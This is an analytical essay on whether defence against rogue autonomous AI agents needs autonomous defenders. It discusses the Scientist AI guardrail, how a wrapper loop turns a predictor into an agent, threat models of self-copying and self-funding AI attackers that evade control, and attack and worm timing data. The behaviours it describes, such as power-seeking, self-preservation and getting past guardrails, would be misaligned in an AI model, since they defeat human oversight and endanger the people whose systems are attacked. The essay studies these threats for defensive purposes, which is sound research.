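# Whether defending against rogue autonomous AI agents requires autonomous AI of one's own

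## What would it mean to defend without an agent?

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing actions over several steps and adjusting to what it observes. A rogue agent acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, or runs with no one in control because somebody released it that way. Defending against rogue agents includes ordinary security work, such as finding intruders in a computer network, as well as protecting people from engineered disease and from machines that can do physical damage. Researchers disagree about whether defenders need autonomous agents of their own. Some would build powerful AI that predicts and explains but never pursues a goal. Others object that such a system could not protect anyone from an attacker that moves faster than people can decide.

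The central proposal in this dispute is the Scientist AI, which deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain events and estimate their probability, with no stake in how they turn out. The paper foresees three uses for it: speeding up scientific research, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping people work out how to build still more capable AI safely. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*), is developing the system.

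### Why the design leaves goals out

Bengio and his co-authors begin with how an agent's goals can go wrong. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the agent follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and departs from it afterwards. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent tends towards self-preservation and power-seeking whatever its developers asked for. Greater capability makes all of this worse, because the agent finds more loopholes and hides its intentions better. Training an AI only to imitate human text does not avoid these problems, since the people who wrote the text had goals too. The evidence consists of theoretical arguments and contrived experiments, and Bengio and his colleagues accept that nobody can say how likely a catastrophe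 is. They invoke the precautionary principle to argue that such a severe harm justifies caution even when its probability is unknown.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree, in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a chess robot can move pieces and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its observations does not, but it acquires a preference as soon as a developer makes one class count double. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

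Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars, intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, to pose the dangers of lost control, so removing any one should prevent most of those dangers. The Scientist AI is intelligent but not goal-directed, and it can do almost nothing except return probabilities. They restrict two pillars, though restricting one might be enough, because agency comes in degrees and could re-emerge. They allow that people might also safely operate narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, which have little knowledge or ability outside driving, if those limits hold, but add that several narrow agents could still collude.

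### The predictor and its guardrail

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories in proportion to their weight. Suppose a staff account logs in from abroad at night, and two theories explain this equally well: the employee is travelling, or a thief has the password. The Scientist AI should report roughly even odds, whereas ordinary training can produce a model that settles on one theory and reports it with confidence.

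The mathematical account that followed, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, the code that queries the Predictor and determines what to release. Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. Contextualization rewrites source texts as records of who claimed what, so the Predictor learns only that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. Consequence invariance means training scores the Predictor on how well it explains a fixed body of data, never on the effects of its answers. The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

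Fornasiere and colleagues describe this research programme as under way, with much left to do. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to generate. They planned to adapt existing language models in the near term, though they expected the result to be less reliable.

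The use closest to defence is the guardrail, a check that estimates the harm of a proposed action and blocks the action above a set threshold. In the 2025 version, the system first considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. The 2026 version compares releasing an answer with withholding it. For a harmful event H,

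Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the guardrail withholds the answer when Δ reaches a threshold α. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, Δ is about 2.3, and a guardrail with α set at 1 would withhold it. When the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, the guardrail can test the upper end of the range, and the choice then widens to deploying, abstaining or deferring, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out. Deferring to a person takes time, which an attack may not leave.

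The guardrail can only check actions that pass through it. A company can route its own agents through a guardrail, but an intruder's agent will not submit its actions for approval. The formula also treats inaction as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and add that a setting where abstaining carries risk needs a separate analysis. A network with an intruder inside it is such a setting, because blocking a proposal to disconnect a server may allow the harm to happen.

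### One phishing alert at four levels of response

Machines can take part in a defence to very different degrees, and people can easily argue past one another about "autonomous defence" if they do not say which degree they mean. Four levels cover most cases: a prediction that a person acts on, a fixed rule that a prediction triggers, a narrow agent, and a general-purpose agent. An invented incident shows how they differ. An employee receives an email that imitates the firm's payroll provider, follows the link and types a password into a fake login page. A few minutes later, the mail system raises an alert.

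An AI that only makes predictions gives an analyst probabilities and reasons, but changes nothing in the network itself. It puts the chance that the email is phishing at 95% and the chance that a stranger now has the password at 70%, and it cites the two-day-old web address behind the link. The analyst then phones the employee and resets the password.

A fixed rule ties an action to an estimated probability. For example, a security team might decide that whenever the chance of a stolen password passes 60%, a program should end every open session on the account and demand a new password. Months later, the program does this within seconds, without a person present. It does the same thing whether the account belongs to an intern or to the manager about to pay the staff, and it doesn't check what happens afterwards. The rule is not an agent because it neither plans nor adjusts.

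A narrow agent has one defensive task, a short planning horizon and a fixed set of actions. Here the task is to contain stolen mail accounts, and the agent may search mailboxes, delete messages, end sessions and force password changes. It finds the same email in forty other mailboxes and deletes it. It sees that three more people followed the link, so it ends their sessions too, and on one of those accounts it finds a new rule that forwards mail to an outside address. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. When the evidence points to a file server outside the mail system, the agent cannot act there and passes the case to an analyst.

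A general-purpose agent, built on a general AI model, plans its own investigation and response with broad tools. It would trace the intruder to the file server, write its own searches of the server's logs, conclude that the intruder is copying customer records, disconnect the server and change the firewall settings. Because nobody listed these steps beforehand, nobody would have checked how disconnecting that server would affect payroll.

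Defending without an agent means relying on predictions, fixed rules and hardening (removing weaknesses before an attack). In LawZero's design, a withheld answer can trigger a fallback that people chose earlier, and every choice the Scaffold makes must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

### The decision deadline

Whether a person can make the decision during an attack depends on how much time is left for it:

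D = time to serious harm − time to detect − time to act

Time to serious harm runs from the start of the attack to the first damage that defenders cannot easily undo. Time to detect runs from the start of the attack to the alert, and time to act is how long the chosen response needs to take effect. Subtracting both from time to serious harm gives the decision deadline, D. A person can decide only if human decision time is shorter than D. Human decision time includes the time to see the alert, understand it and often find a colleague with the authority to approve the response. The table applies the formula to the phishing case, with invented figures in minutes.

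| Situation | Time to serious harm | Time to detect | Time to act | D | Human decision time | Who can decide in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder works by hand, office hours | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 15 | An analyst |
| Same intruder, three in the morning | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 50 | A rule or an agent |
| Automated intruder, office hours | 24 | 20 | 5 | −1 | 15 | Nobody |

Against an automated intruder, a defensive agent that decides instantly after this alert still acts too late. Defenders have to detect the theft sooner, make the response take effect faster, or harden the network so that an intruder can't get far quickly with a stolen password. An agent might help detect the theft or carry out the response, but so might a better predictor or a simpler procedure.

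In the night-time case, which bears more directly on the dispute, D is too short for the analyst, but a fixed rule still meets it because people made the decision months earlier. A short deadline by itself therefore shows that the decision must be made before the alert arrives, not that defenders need an agent. The argument for an agent also requires that people could not have written down the right response in advance, either because the situation is too unusual or because the attacker changes course. An intruder who loses one account may switch to another, and every such move starts a new deadline, probably a shorter one, since the intruder now knows the network.

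The formula also leaves out uncertainty. Defenders do not know the time to serious harm while an attack is in progress, and those who plan for the average attack will be too slow for the fast ones. D does not measure whether a response is correct either. For example, a defender could end a session in two seconds when the employee was only travelling.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

A simple program can turn a predictor into an agent without changing the predictor. Bengio and colleagues described this method in 2025 as a risk in their own design. The program asks the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next, given everything observed so far. It carries out the answer and includes the results in the next question. Each question on its own is a request for a prediction, and the predictor keeps no memory between questions. The program holds the goal and the memory and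 supplies the affordances, while the predictor supplies the intelligence, so the combined system has all three pillars of agency.

Developers already build agents from language models in much this way. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but the code around it can easily make it so, because the text it imitates comes from people pursuing goals. Evidence about the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's behavior. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model's answers reveal how an agent built on it will behave, because the two can differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper concerns language models and describes its evidence as preliminary, but the same gap would exist between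 a safe predictor and a defensive agent built from it.

LawZero proposes several barriers. Users of a public version could not ask how an agent would behave, which is the question that drives the loop, and a second copy of the system would screen queries for likely harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) assigns any searching or tool use to separate, auditable code behind the guardrail. These barriers restrain outside users, but an organisation that runs the system itself could remove them, and a defender facing short deadlines would have a reason to.

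The mathematical guarantee does not cover this case. Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove that, at any point in training, the probability of having produced a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgements. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. However, the theorem does not assume independence, and they concede that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

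The proof covers only misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, groups of interacting Predictors or the safety of agentic scaffolds, and according to the abstract, the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". It also does not cover adversarial queries or prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an AI will read. This matters for defense because attackers write some of what a defensive system has to read, such as phishing emails. Bengio and his co-authors expect contextualization to give partial protection, since it would turn a planted command into a record that somebody wrote it, but they have not shown this. They leave safety cases for agents built on the Predictor to future work, though they had already acknowledged in 2025 that defending humanity against a rogue system might require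 a safe agentic superintelligence.

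## Why might only an agent be able to stop an agent?

The case for giving defenders agents of their own rests on four premises:

1. Rogue AI agents will exist, even if most developers are careful.
2. Some of them will do serious harm sooner than a person can choose a response.
3. To prevent that harm, something other than a person must choose the response during the attack.
4. Only an agent can choose it well enough.

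If all four are true, people who refuse to build defensive agents leave themselves open to attacks that they could have stopped. The argument applies only to attacks with a particular timing:

agent's decision time < D < human decision time

Outside that window, either an analyst has time to decide or the agent is too late as well.

The easiest premise to support is that rogue agents exist, because one careless developer or malicious group is enough to produce one. AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. An agent's goals may differ from its operator's, an adversary may take over its communications or memory, or several agents may interact in ways nobody predicted. In 2026, AI agents entered real systems without authorisation.

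Even if defenders have to respond quickly, hardening and fixed rules might be enough. To show otherwise, supporters of defensive agents have to explain how a rogue agent differs from the automated attacks that defenders already face.

### What a rogue agent could do that a worm cannot

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a simple program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about a tenth of all computers on the internet within 24 hours, so an attacker doesn't need intelligence to be fast. Security researchers use the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) for a more capable attacker, an AI system that can plan and run attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight. To qualify, it must at least match ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million.

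| Situation | Scripted malware | HACCA |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders block a known signature | Copies that share the signature fail together | Copies can vary their code and behaviour |
| Defenders cut the link to its operator | It often stalls | It keeps working towards its goal |
| It reaches an unfamiliar system | It has only the tools it arrived with | It can study the system and build or download what it needs |
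| Defenders start to coordinate | It carries on as programmed | It can break into their chat and phone systems |
| It runs short of money or computers | It depends on its operator | It can steal money or take over more computers |

A HACCA would have more trouble copying itself than a worm would, because a leading AI model's files can run to terabytes. A HACCA that used a publicly available model could carry only its own small files and download the model again later. One such model takes up about 15 gigabytes, while a file of custom adjustments to it can be as small as 30 megabytes. Until the download finished, the copy would behave like ordinary malware with instructions for restoring itself.

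In early 2026 the researchers who described these systems judged that AI could not yet run a whole campaign unaided. Their rough threshold was the ability to do a month of skilled human work, about 192 hours. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, could complete software tasks that take people about six and a half hours half the time. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach the threshold in late 2028. For cyber tasks, the starting length was shorter and the doubling time was eight months, which gave a date in 2030. Progress has since looked faster. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured a doubling time of about four months at an 80% success rate. At that pace both dates would move to the second half of 2027. These extrapolations are crude, and a campaign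 may need more reliability than they assume, because some steps in an attack allow only one attempt. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5.2 could complete only tasks of up to 55 minutes.

A HACCA becomes a rogue agent only if people lose control of it or release it with nobody in charge. Early rogue HACCAs might fail to earn enough to pay for their own computing, and their goals might drift. Even a self-sustaining population might stay small under constant pressure from the authorities, as cybercrime does today. The same researchers see a possible role for defensive HACCAs in defence and intelligence agencies. For many organisations, though, they prefer limited tools that are easy to deploy, because a defensive agent with wide access would be very dangerous if an intruder took control of it.

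### Speed, adaptation, scale and pursuit

Supporters of defensive agents give four reasons why only an agent could stop another agent. Speed alone is a weak reason, because a fixed rule reacts at least as fast as an agent. Speed matters more when an attack involves many moves. Suppose an intruder switches accounts every two minutes and an analyst needs fifteen minutes to deal with each switch. After an hour, the intruder has made thirty moves and the analyst has answered four. A fixed rule could keep up if somebody had foreseen each kind of move.

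An attacker that adapts to countermeasures is hard to plan for. The author of a playbook has to anticipate the attacker's reply to each response, then choose the next response, and so on. If the attacker has five plausible replies each time, five rounds produce 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences, while an agent has to handle only the one that happens. This is the best reason to want an agent rather than a rule. Still, many of those sequences might call for the same action, such as disconnecting a machine, so a short playbook could cover them. Simple defences can also exploit adaptive attackers' weaknesses. In one experiment, attackers that ran on language models directed about 90% of their commands at decoys.

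Defenders may need agents because rogue AI could cause more incidents than human analysts can handle. Well-resourced criminal groups such as Conti have had 50 to 100 people, whereas an AI operation could do the work of hundreds or thousands. A thousand simultaneous alerts at fifteen minutes each would take 250 hours of analysts' time, more than three working days for a team of ten. Agents can work through the alerts in parallel, but so can automated rules, which cost less to run. Running AI may also cost defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can choose one way in while a defender has to watch them all. Agents would help most where incidents are both numerous and unlike one another.

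Finally, defenders may have to pursue an attacker that moves and copies itself. If each copy makes r new copies per hour, and defenders remove a fraction c of all copies per hour, the number of copies N changes at the rate

dN/dt = (r − c)N.

A population of rogue agents shrinks only if defenders remove copies faster than the agents make new ones. People who have to find each disguised copy by hand will probably remove them slowly, whereas a defensive agent could use what it finds on one machine to decide where to look next. That search would soon lead to computers owned by other people in other countries. Someone with legal authority has to permit each entry, and a defensive agent cannot grant itself that permission. Cloud companies, police forces and governments with competing interests would have to cooperate, which may take much longer than any technical decision.

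### Why Gwern expects agents to beat tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes a more general argument for agents. It argues that they will outcompete tool AIs, which only inform or advise people, partly because people slow tools down. Under Amdahl's law, the time taken by the rest of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. In the phishing case, the analyst's decision took 15 of the 40 minutes, so even instantaneous detection and response could make the defence at most 2.7 times faster. People may also stop improving the results. Gwern writes that in chess contests between teams that each combined humans and computers, the humans at first improved on the program's choices, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the games.

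Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to collect and where to use its computing power learns more than one that receives a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Similarly, a defensive agent that can search a suspicious server may learn more than a predictor limited to the logs it is given.

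The essay includes a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. If T is the set of things a tool can do and A is the larger set open to an agent, then for any measure of performance V,

max V over A ≥ max V over T,

because an agent can always choose to do nothing but give advice. Gwern states two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when action does not help, and its time horizon must be long enough to repay the cost of exploring. Defence may not meet either condition, since serious attacks are rare and an agent cannot freely experiment on a working hospital network. The proof also takes for granted that the agent pursues its owner's goals, which is exactly what Bengio and his colleagues doubt. And because the two sides can be equal, it leaves open whether a tool would be good enough for a given task.

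*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan their resources allow, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources. A defender who asked a predictor how to stop a fast intruder could get the same advice.

Critics of Gwern argue that most of a system's intelligence comes from training large models to predict fixed data, and that agents are one specialised use of these models. Gwern also cites Eric Drexler's dissenting view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that tools for narrow domains will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern allows that regulation, or fear of rare disasters such as a hacked drone fleet, could slow or stop the adoption of agents. Gwern's essay is therefore better evidence that defenders will feel pressure to use agents than that they cannot survive without them.

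### The strategy-stealing assumption

Strategy-stealing is a game theory argument about symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies the idea to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much influence, in a flexible form that they can decide later how to use. If people held 99 times the AI's resources, they could expect to gain about 99 times its influence.

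The strategy-stealing assumption supports defensive agents only indirectly. If the attacker's best strategy relies on an agent that plans and reacts in seconds, people need something that works about as well, and an agent that serves them is the obvious candidate. A group that refuses to use agents may have no analogous strategy. But the assumption is about shares of long-run influence, and people could keep a large share and still lose a power grid in the meantime.

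In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its users will inherit their mistakes and won't be able to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that users can give a broad instruction, such as to gain influence and keep them in control of it, and let a capable AI judge which resources matter. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

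Timing is another difficulty, because people cannot copy a surprise attack if they don't know that the attacker exists. Critics have also used a small game to show that equal options can fail to protect the side with more to lose. People value their own victory at 3, the rogue AI's victory at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. The AI values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. People move first, and they can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives them a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If they pass, the AI gets the same three options, and if both pass, each side has an even chance of winning. The AI would press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. People therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so they surrender. But if people valued the AI's victory at less than 1.8, as they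 surely would if it meant extinction, they would press the button.

### The security industry's case

The security industry makes a simpler case that rests mainly on speed. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Curt Aubley (2026) says autonomous AI lets defenders find and fix threats at machine speed, and urges them to take AI "off the leash". Yagub Rahimov, an AI security expert, warns that swarms of AI agents are turning attacks into coordinated operations that human-led defences may struggle to match, though he sees no need for panic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *AI expert warns 'machine-speed' cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*). Rik Ferguson (2026) is more cautious in *Assume Autonomy*. He wants security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before machine-speed decisions, including those made by defensive systems, outpace human control.

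Companies that sell automated defence have an interest in the argument that people are too slow, and some of them also supply the evidence for it. CrowdStrike publishes figures on how quickly intruders move and sells software that responds to them. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which a client pays for an attack on its own systems to find their weaknesses. In 2024 XBOW reported that its AI had matched a tester with more than 20 years' experience on about 100 challenges, taking 28 minutes against the tester's 40 hours. The comparison is XBOW's own, and it measures how fast AI finds weaknesses, which defenders could fix before any intruder arrived. The speed claim may still be true, but a script also runs at machine speed, so buyers need separate evidence that they need an agent.

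### Which premise each opponent rejects

People who want to delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities are trying to make the first premise false, or at least to postpone the arrival of rogue agents in large numbers. Others doubt that rogue agents can always act within the decision deadline, especially when an attack involves slow physical steps. Advocates of hardening, such as the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, deny that defenders must always choose a response during the attack, because speed helps an intruder little when there is no weakness to exploit.

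Advocates of pre-authorised responses, such as the fixed rule in the phishing case, accept that a person may be too slow but deny that only an agent can replace one. Those who favour narrow agents accept that defenders need some autonomy but deny that they need a general-purpose agent. Bengio and his colleagues leave the fourth premise open. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects instead that defenders with helpful AI could still lose to an AI that has escaped control. He can grant all four premises, because even if only an agent could stop a rogue agent, the defenders' agent might still fail.

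## How fast must a cyber defender respond?

An intruder usually gets into a network through a software flaw or a stolen login, then moves from the first machine to others, copies data and, in some attacks, destroys systems. Defenders who miss one stage can still stop the next, so each stage has its own deadline for a decision. Nearly all published timings come from companies that sell defences and see mainly the attacks on their own customers. The figures are therefore a better guide to how fast attacks can be than to how fast they usually are.

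### From a new flaw to the first attack on it

When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, defenders have to hear about it, decide how urgent it is, and test and install a patch. Google's threat analysts estimate that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A negative figure means that attacks began before the patch came out. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins, concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that this is now routine. However, a mean of −7 days does not show that most attacks come before the patch. If attackers first exploited nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth flaw 97 days before its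 patch, the mean would also be −7.

VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, measures the share of them that attackers were using on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) puts that share at 28.96% for 2025, up from 23.6% for 2024. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026* (2026), a summary of VulnCheck's later data. Attackers also ignore most flaws. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the number of flaws newly known to be under attack was 1.4% of the number published in the same six months.

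The Zero Day Clock shows the steepest fall in the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack. Sergej Epp, security chief at the vendor Sysdig, runs this dashboard using 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits. The median was 771 days in 2018 and 84 days in 2021, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI on software* puts it at about one day now. Part of the fall comes from the way the dashboard counts. StackHawk (2026), another vendor, points out that recent years look faster than they are because the data can't yet include flaws that attackers will first exploit years from now.

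This bias could have produced the negative figure for 2026 (−23 hours), although StackHawk argues that it could not have. Suppose attackers exploit 40 of 100 flaws before disclosure and the other 60 afterwards. If only 30 of those 60 later attacks have happened so far, 40 of the 70 known cases are negative, so the median is negative. Once all 60 have happened, the median will be positive.

Attackers move quickly once working attack code is public. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that in the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed among the security company's own customers, for flaws with public attack code, came within 48 hours of the code's release. A company that notices the release after 8 hours and needs 24 hours to test and install the patch has 48 − 8 − 24 = 16 hours to decide if it wants to finish within that window, which is enough for people.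 The difficulty is choosing among the roughly 35,000 flaws that VulnCheck's figures imply for that half-year. A predictor with no goals could help by estimating which ones attackers will use.

When attackers exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, defenders can't respond at this stage because they don't know the flaw exists. An AI agent that reacts to announcements has no advantage over a human analyst here, and both have to catch the intruder later.

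### From the first machine to the others

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move to another machine after first gaining access. Until then, defenders may be able to end the attack by isolating a single computer. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average was 65% faster than in 2024, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

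Kutscher reports an even steeper fall in the time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over, which happens in some attacks. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the hand-off is nearly automatic, but the 22 seconds does not measure the time until somebody does damage. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection. Mandiant saw hand-offs in only 9% of its 2025 investigations.

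Slow detection often matters more than slow decisions. The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days, and organisations that discovered the intruder themselves took about nine days. If an intruder moves to other systems after 29 minutes and the alert comes nine days later, even an instant response is too late to prevent that move.

The 14-day and 29-minute figures can both be right because the two companies see different attacks. CrowdStrike watches networks that already run its detection software, while many clients call in Mandiant only after their own defences have failed. A company planning its defence needs to know which group it resembles.

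### Data theft and destruction

Data theft usually comes later. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, handled more than 750 major incidents between October 2024 and September 2025. The fastest 25% of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement.

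The fastest data thieves don't move between machines. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that phones employees, pretends to be IT staff and takes over their single sign-on accounts, which open many online services with one login. In one attack, the group began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. A defender watching for movement between machines would miss this attack, because the thief needs only one. Ending the session quickly may still limit the loss, but the defender can't recover files already stolen.

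Timings for destruction are scarcer. In the 70-minute case, the second group eventually destroyed the victim's backups and encrypted its servers, so the victim had more than 70 minutes from the first infection. But the encryption itself can be sudden, because an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one computer, can disable all of them at once.

Backups affect how quickly a defender must respond, because a company with intact copies can restore its encrypted servers. Ransomware groups therefore now also target backups, and in one 2025 case they wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage. Kutscher advises companies to keep backups in storage that nobody can alter, separate from the main login system. This would give defenders more time to respond.

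### How fast a worm can spread

Because a worm spreads with no operator, it gives defenders the least time. If N machines are vulnerable and I of them are infected, the number infected grows at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N).

β is the number of new victims each infected machine would find per second if all the others were still vulnerable. The factor in brackets is the share of machines the worm has not yet reached, so growth is exponential at first and slows as victims run out. The classic internet address system has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion. If each infected machine tries r random addresses per second, β = rN/2³².

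Slammer began attacking Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. That makes β equal to ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.08 per second. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 after about 16.2 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. According to the full equation, which accounts for the shrinking supply of victims, Slammer would have infected half of the 75,000 machines after 2.3 minutes and 90% after 2.7.

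*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* reports that the real worm followed the equation for about 40 seconds before its own traffic slowed it down. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), by the same researchers, reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The whole worm fitted in one small packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed without waiting for replies. Early on, each machine tried about 4,000 addresses per second. After about three minutes, the infected machines together were trying 55 million per second, and many networks had no capacity left. But at that rate the worm sent as many probes as there are internet addresses every 78 seconds, so the slowdown gave defenders only a few more minutes.

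Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001, waited for replies from the machines it contacted. The number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes, and the worm took about 14 hours to infect nearly 360,000 of them. Human defenders have hours to respond to a worm that spreads at that speed.

Many sites began blocking Slammer within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider a quick response, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. The blocking only reduced the flood of traffic. Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a port that few essential services need. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic might have done more harm than the worm. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and machines that had it were safe however fast the worm spread.

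### How soon containment has to act

Two years after Code Red, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated what it would take to contain such a worm. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine trying 10 addresses per second. Reaction time included detecting the worm, warning every participant and switching on the block. They counted an outbreak as contained if it had infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Because a worm that finds victims early by luck spreads much faster than average, they ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged the defence by the 95th percentile. After four hours without a defence, the average outbreak had infected 55% of vulnerable machines, and one at the 95th percentile had infected 80%.

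"Internet Quarantine" compared two ways of blocking the worm. Blacklisting drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, and it worked only if defenders reacted within 20 minutes. In the worm equation, β = 10 × 360,000 / 2³², or about 0.0008 per second, so each infected machine finds a new victim roughly every 20 minutes, and defenders have to isolate it before then. Content filtering drops any packet that contains the worm's signature. It worked if defenders reacted within two hours, because a single sample was enough to block every copy.

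Filtering works this well only if all copies look alike. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its code for every victim, filtering would be no better than blacklisting, and defenders would have 20 minutes to respond instead of two hours. A rogue agent could vary its copies this way, so what it learns about signatures may matter more to defenders than how fast it thinks.

The required reaction times shrink as worms become more aggressive:

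| Addresses tried per second by each machine | Reaction time with blacklisting | Reaction time with content filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no more than 1% infected) | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 (no more than 10% infected) | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | not given | 2 minutes |

Elsewhere the paper links the 18 minutes to 1% infected, but 10% fits the other results better, because a worm ten times as fast should cut the two-hour limit for 1% to 12 minutes. The spread depends only on the product of r and N, so Slammer's 75,000 machines, each scanning 4,000 addresses per second, were equivalent to the simulated 360,000 machines scanning about 830 each. Defenders would have had a little over two minutes to detect Slammer and block it everywhere.

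These times assume that the whole internet takes part in filtering. When the researchers limited filtering to a random 75% of customer networks and allowed two hours to react, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5% of vulnerable machines, since most traffic passes through those providers.

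Against a worm ten times as aggressive, even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but an infected machine could still find a new victim through the remaining 1% about every three hours. By the worm equation, the infection could then grow more than a thousandfold in a day. To close those paths, the companies that control them would have to agree before the outbreak to filter traffic, however good an agent's decisions were.

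### How fast are AI agents?

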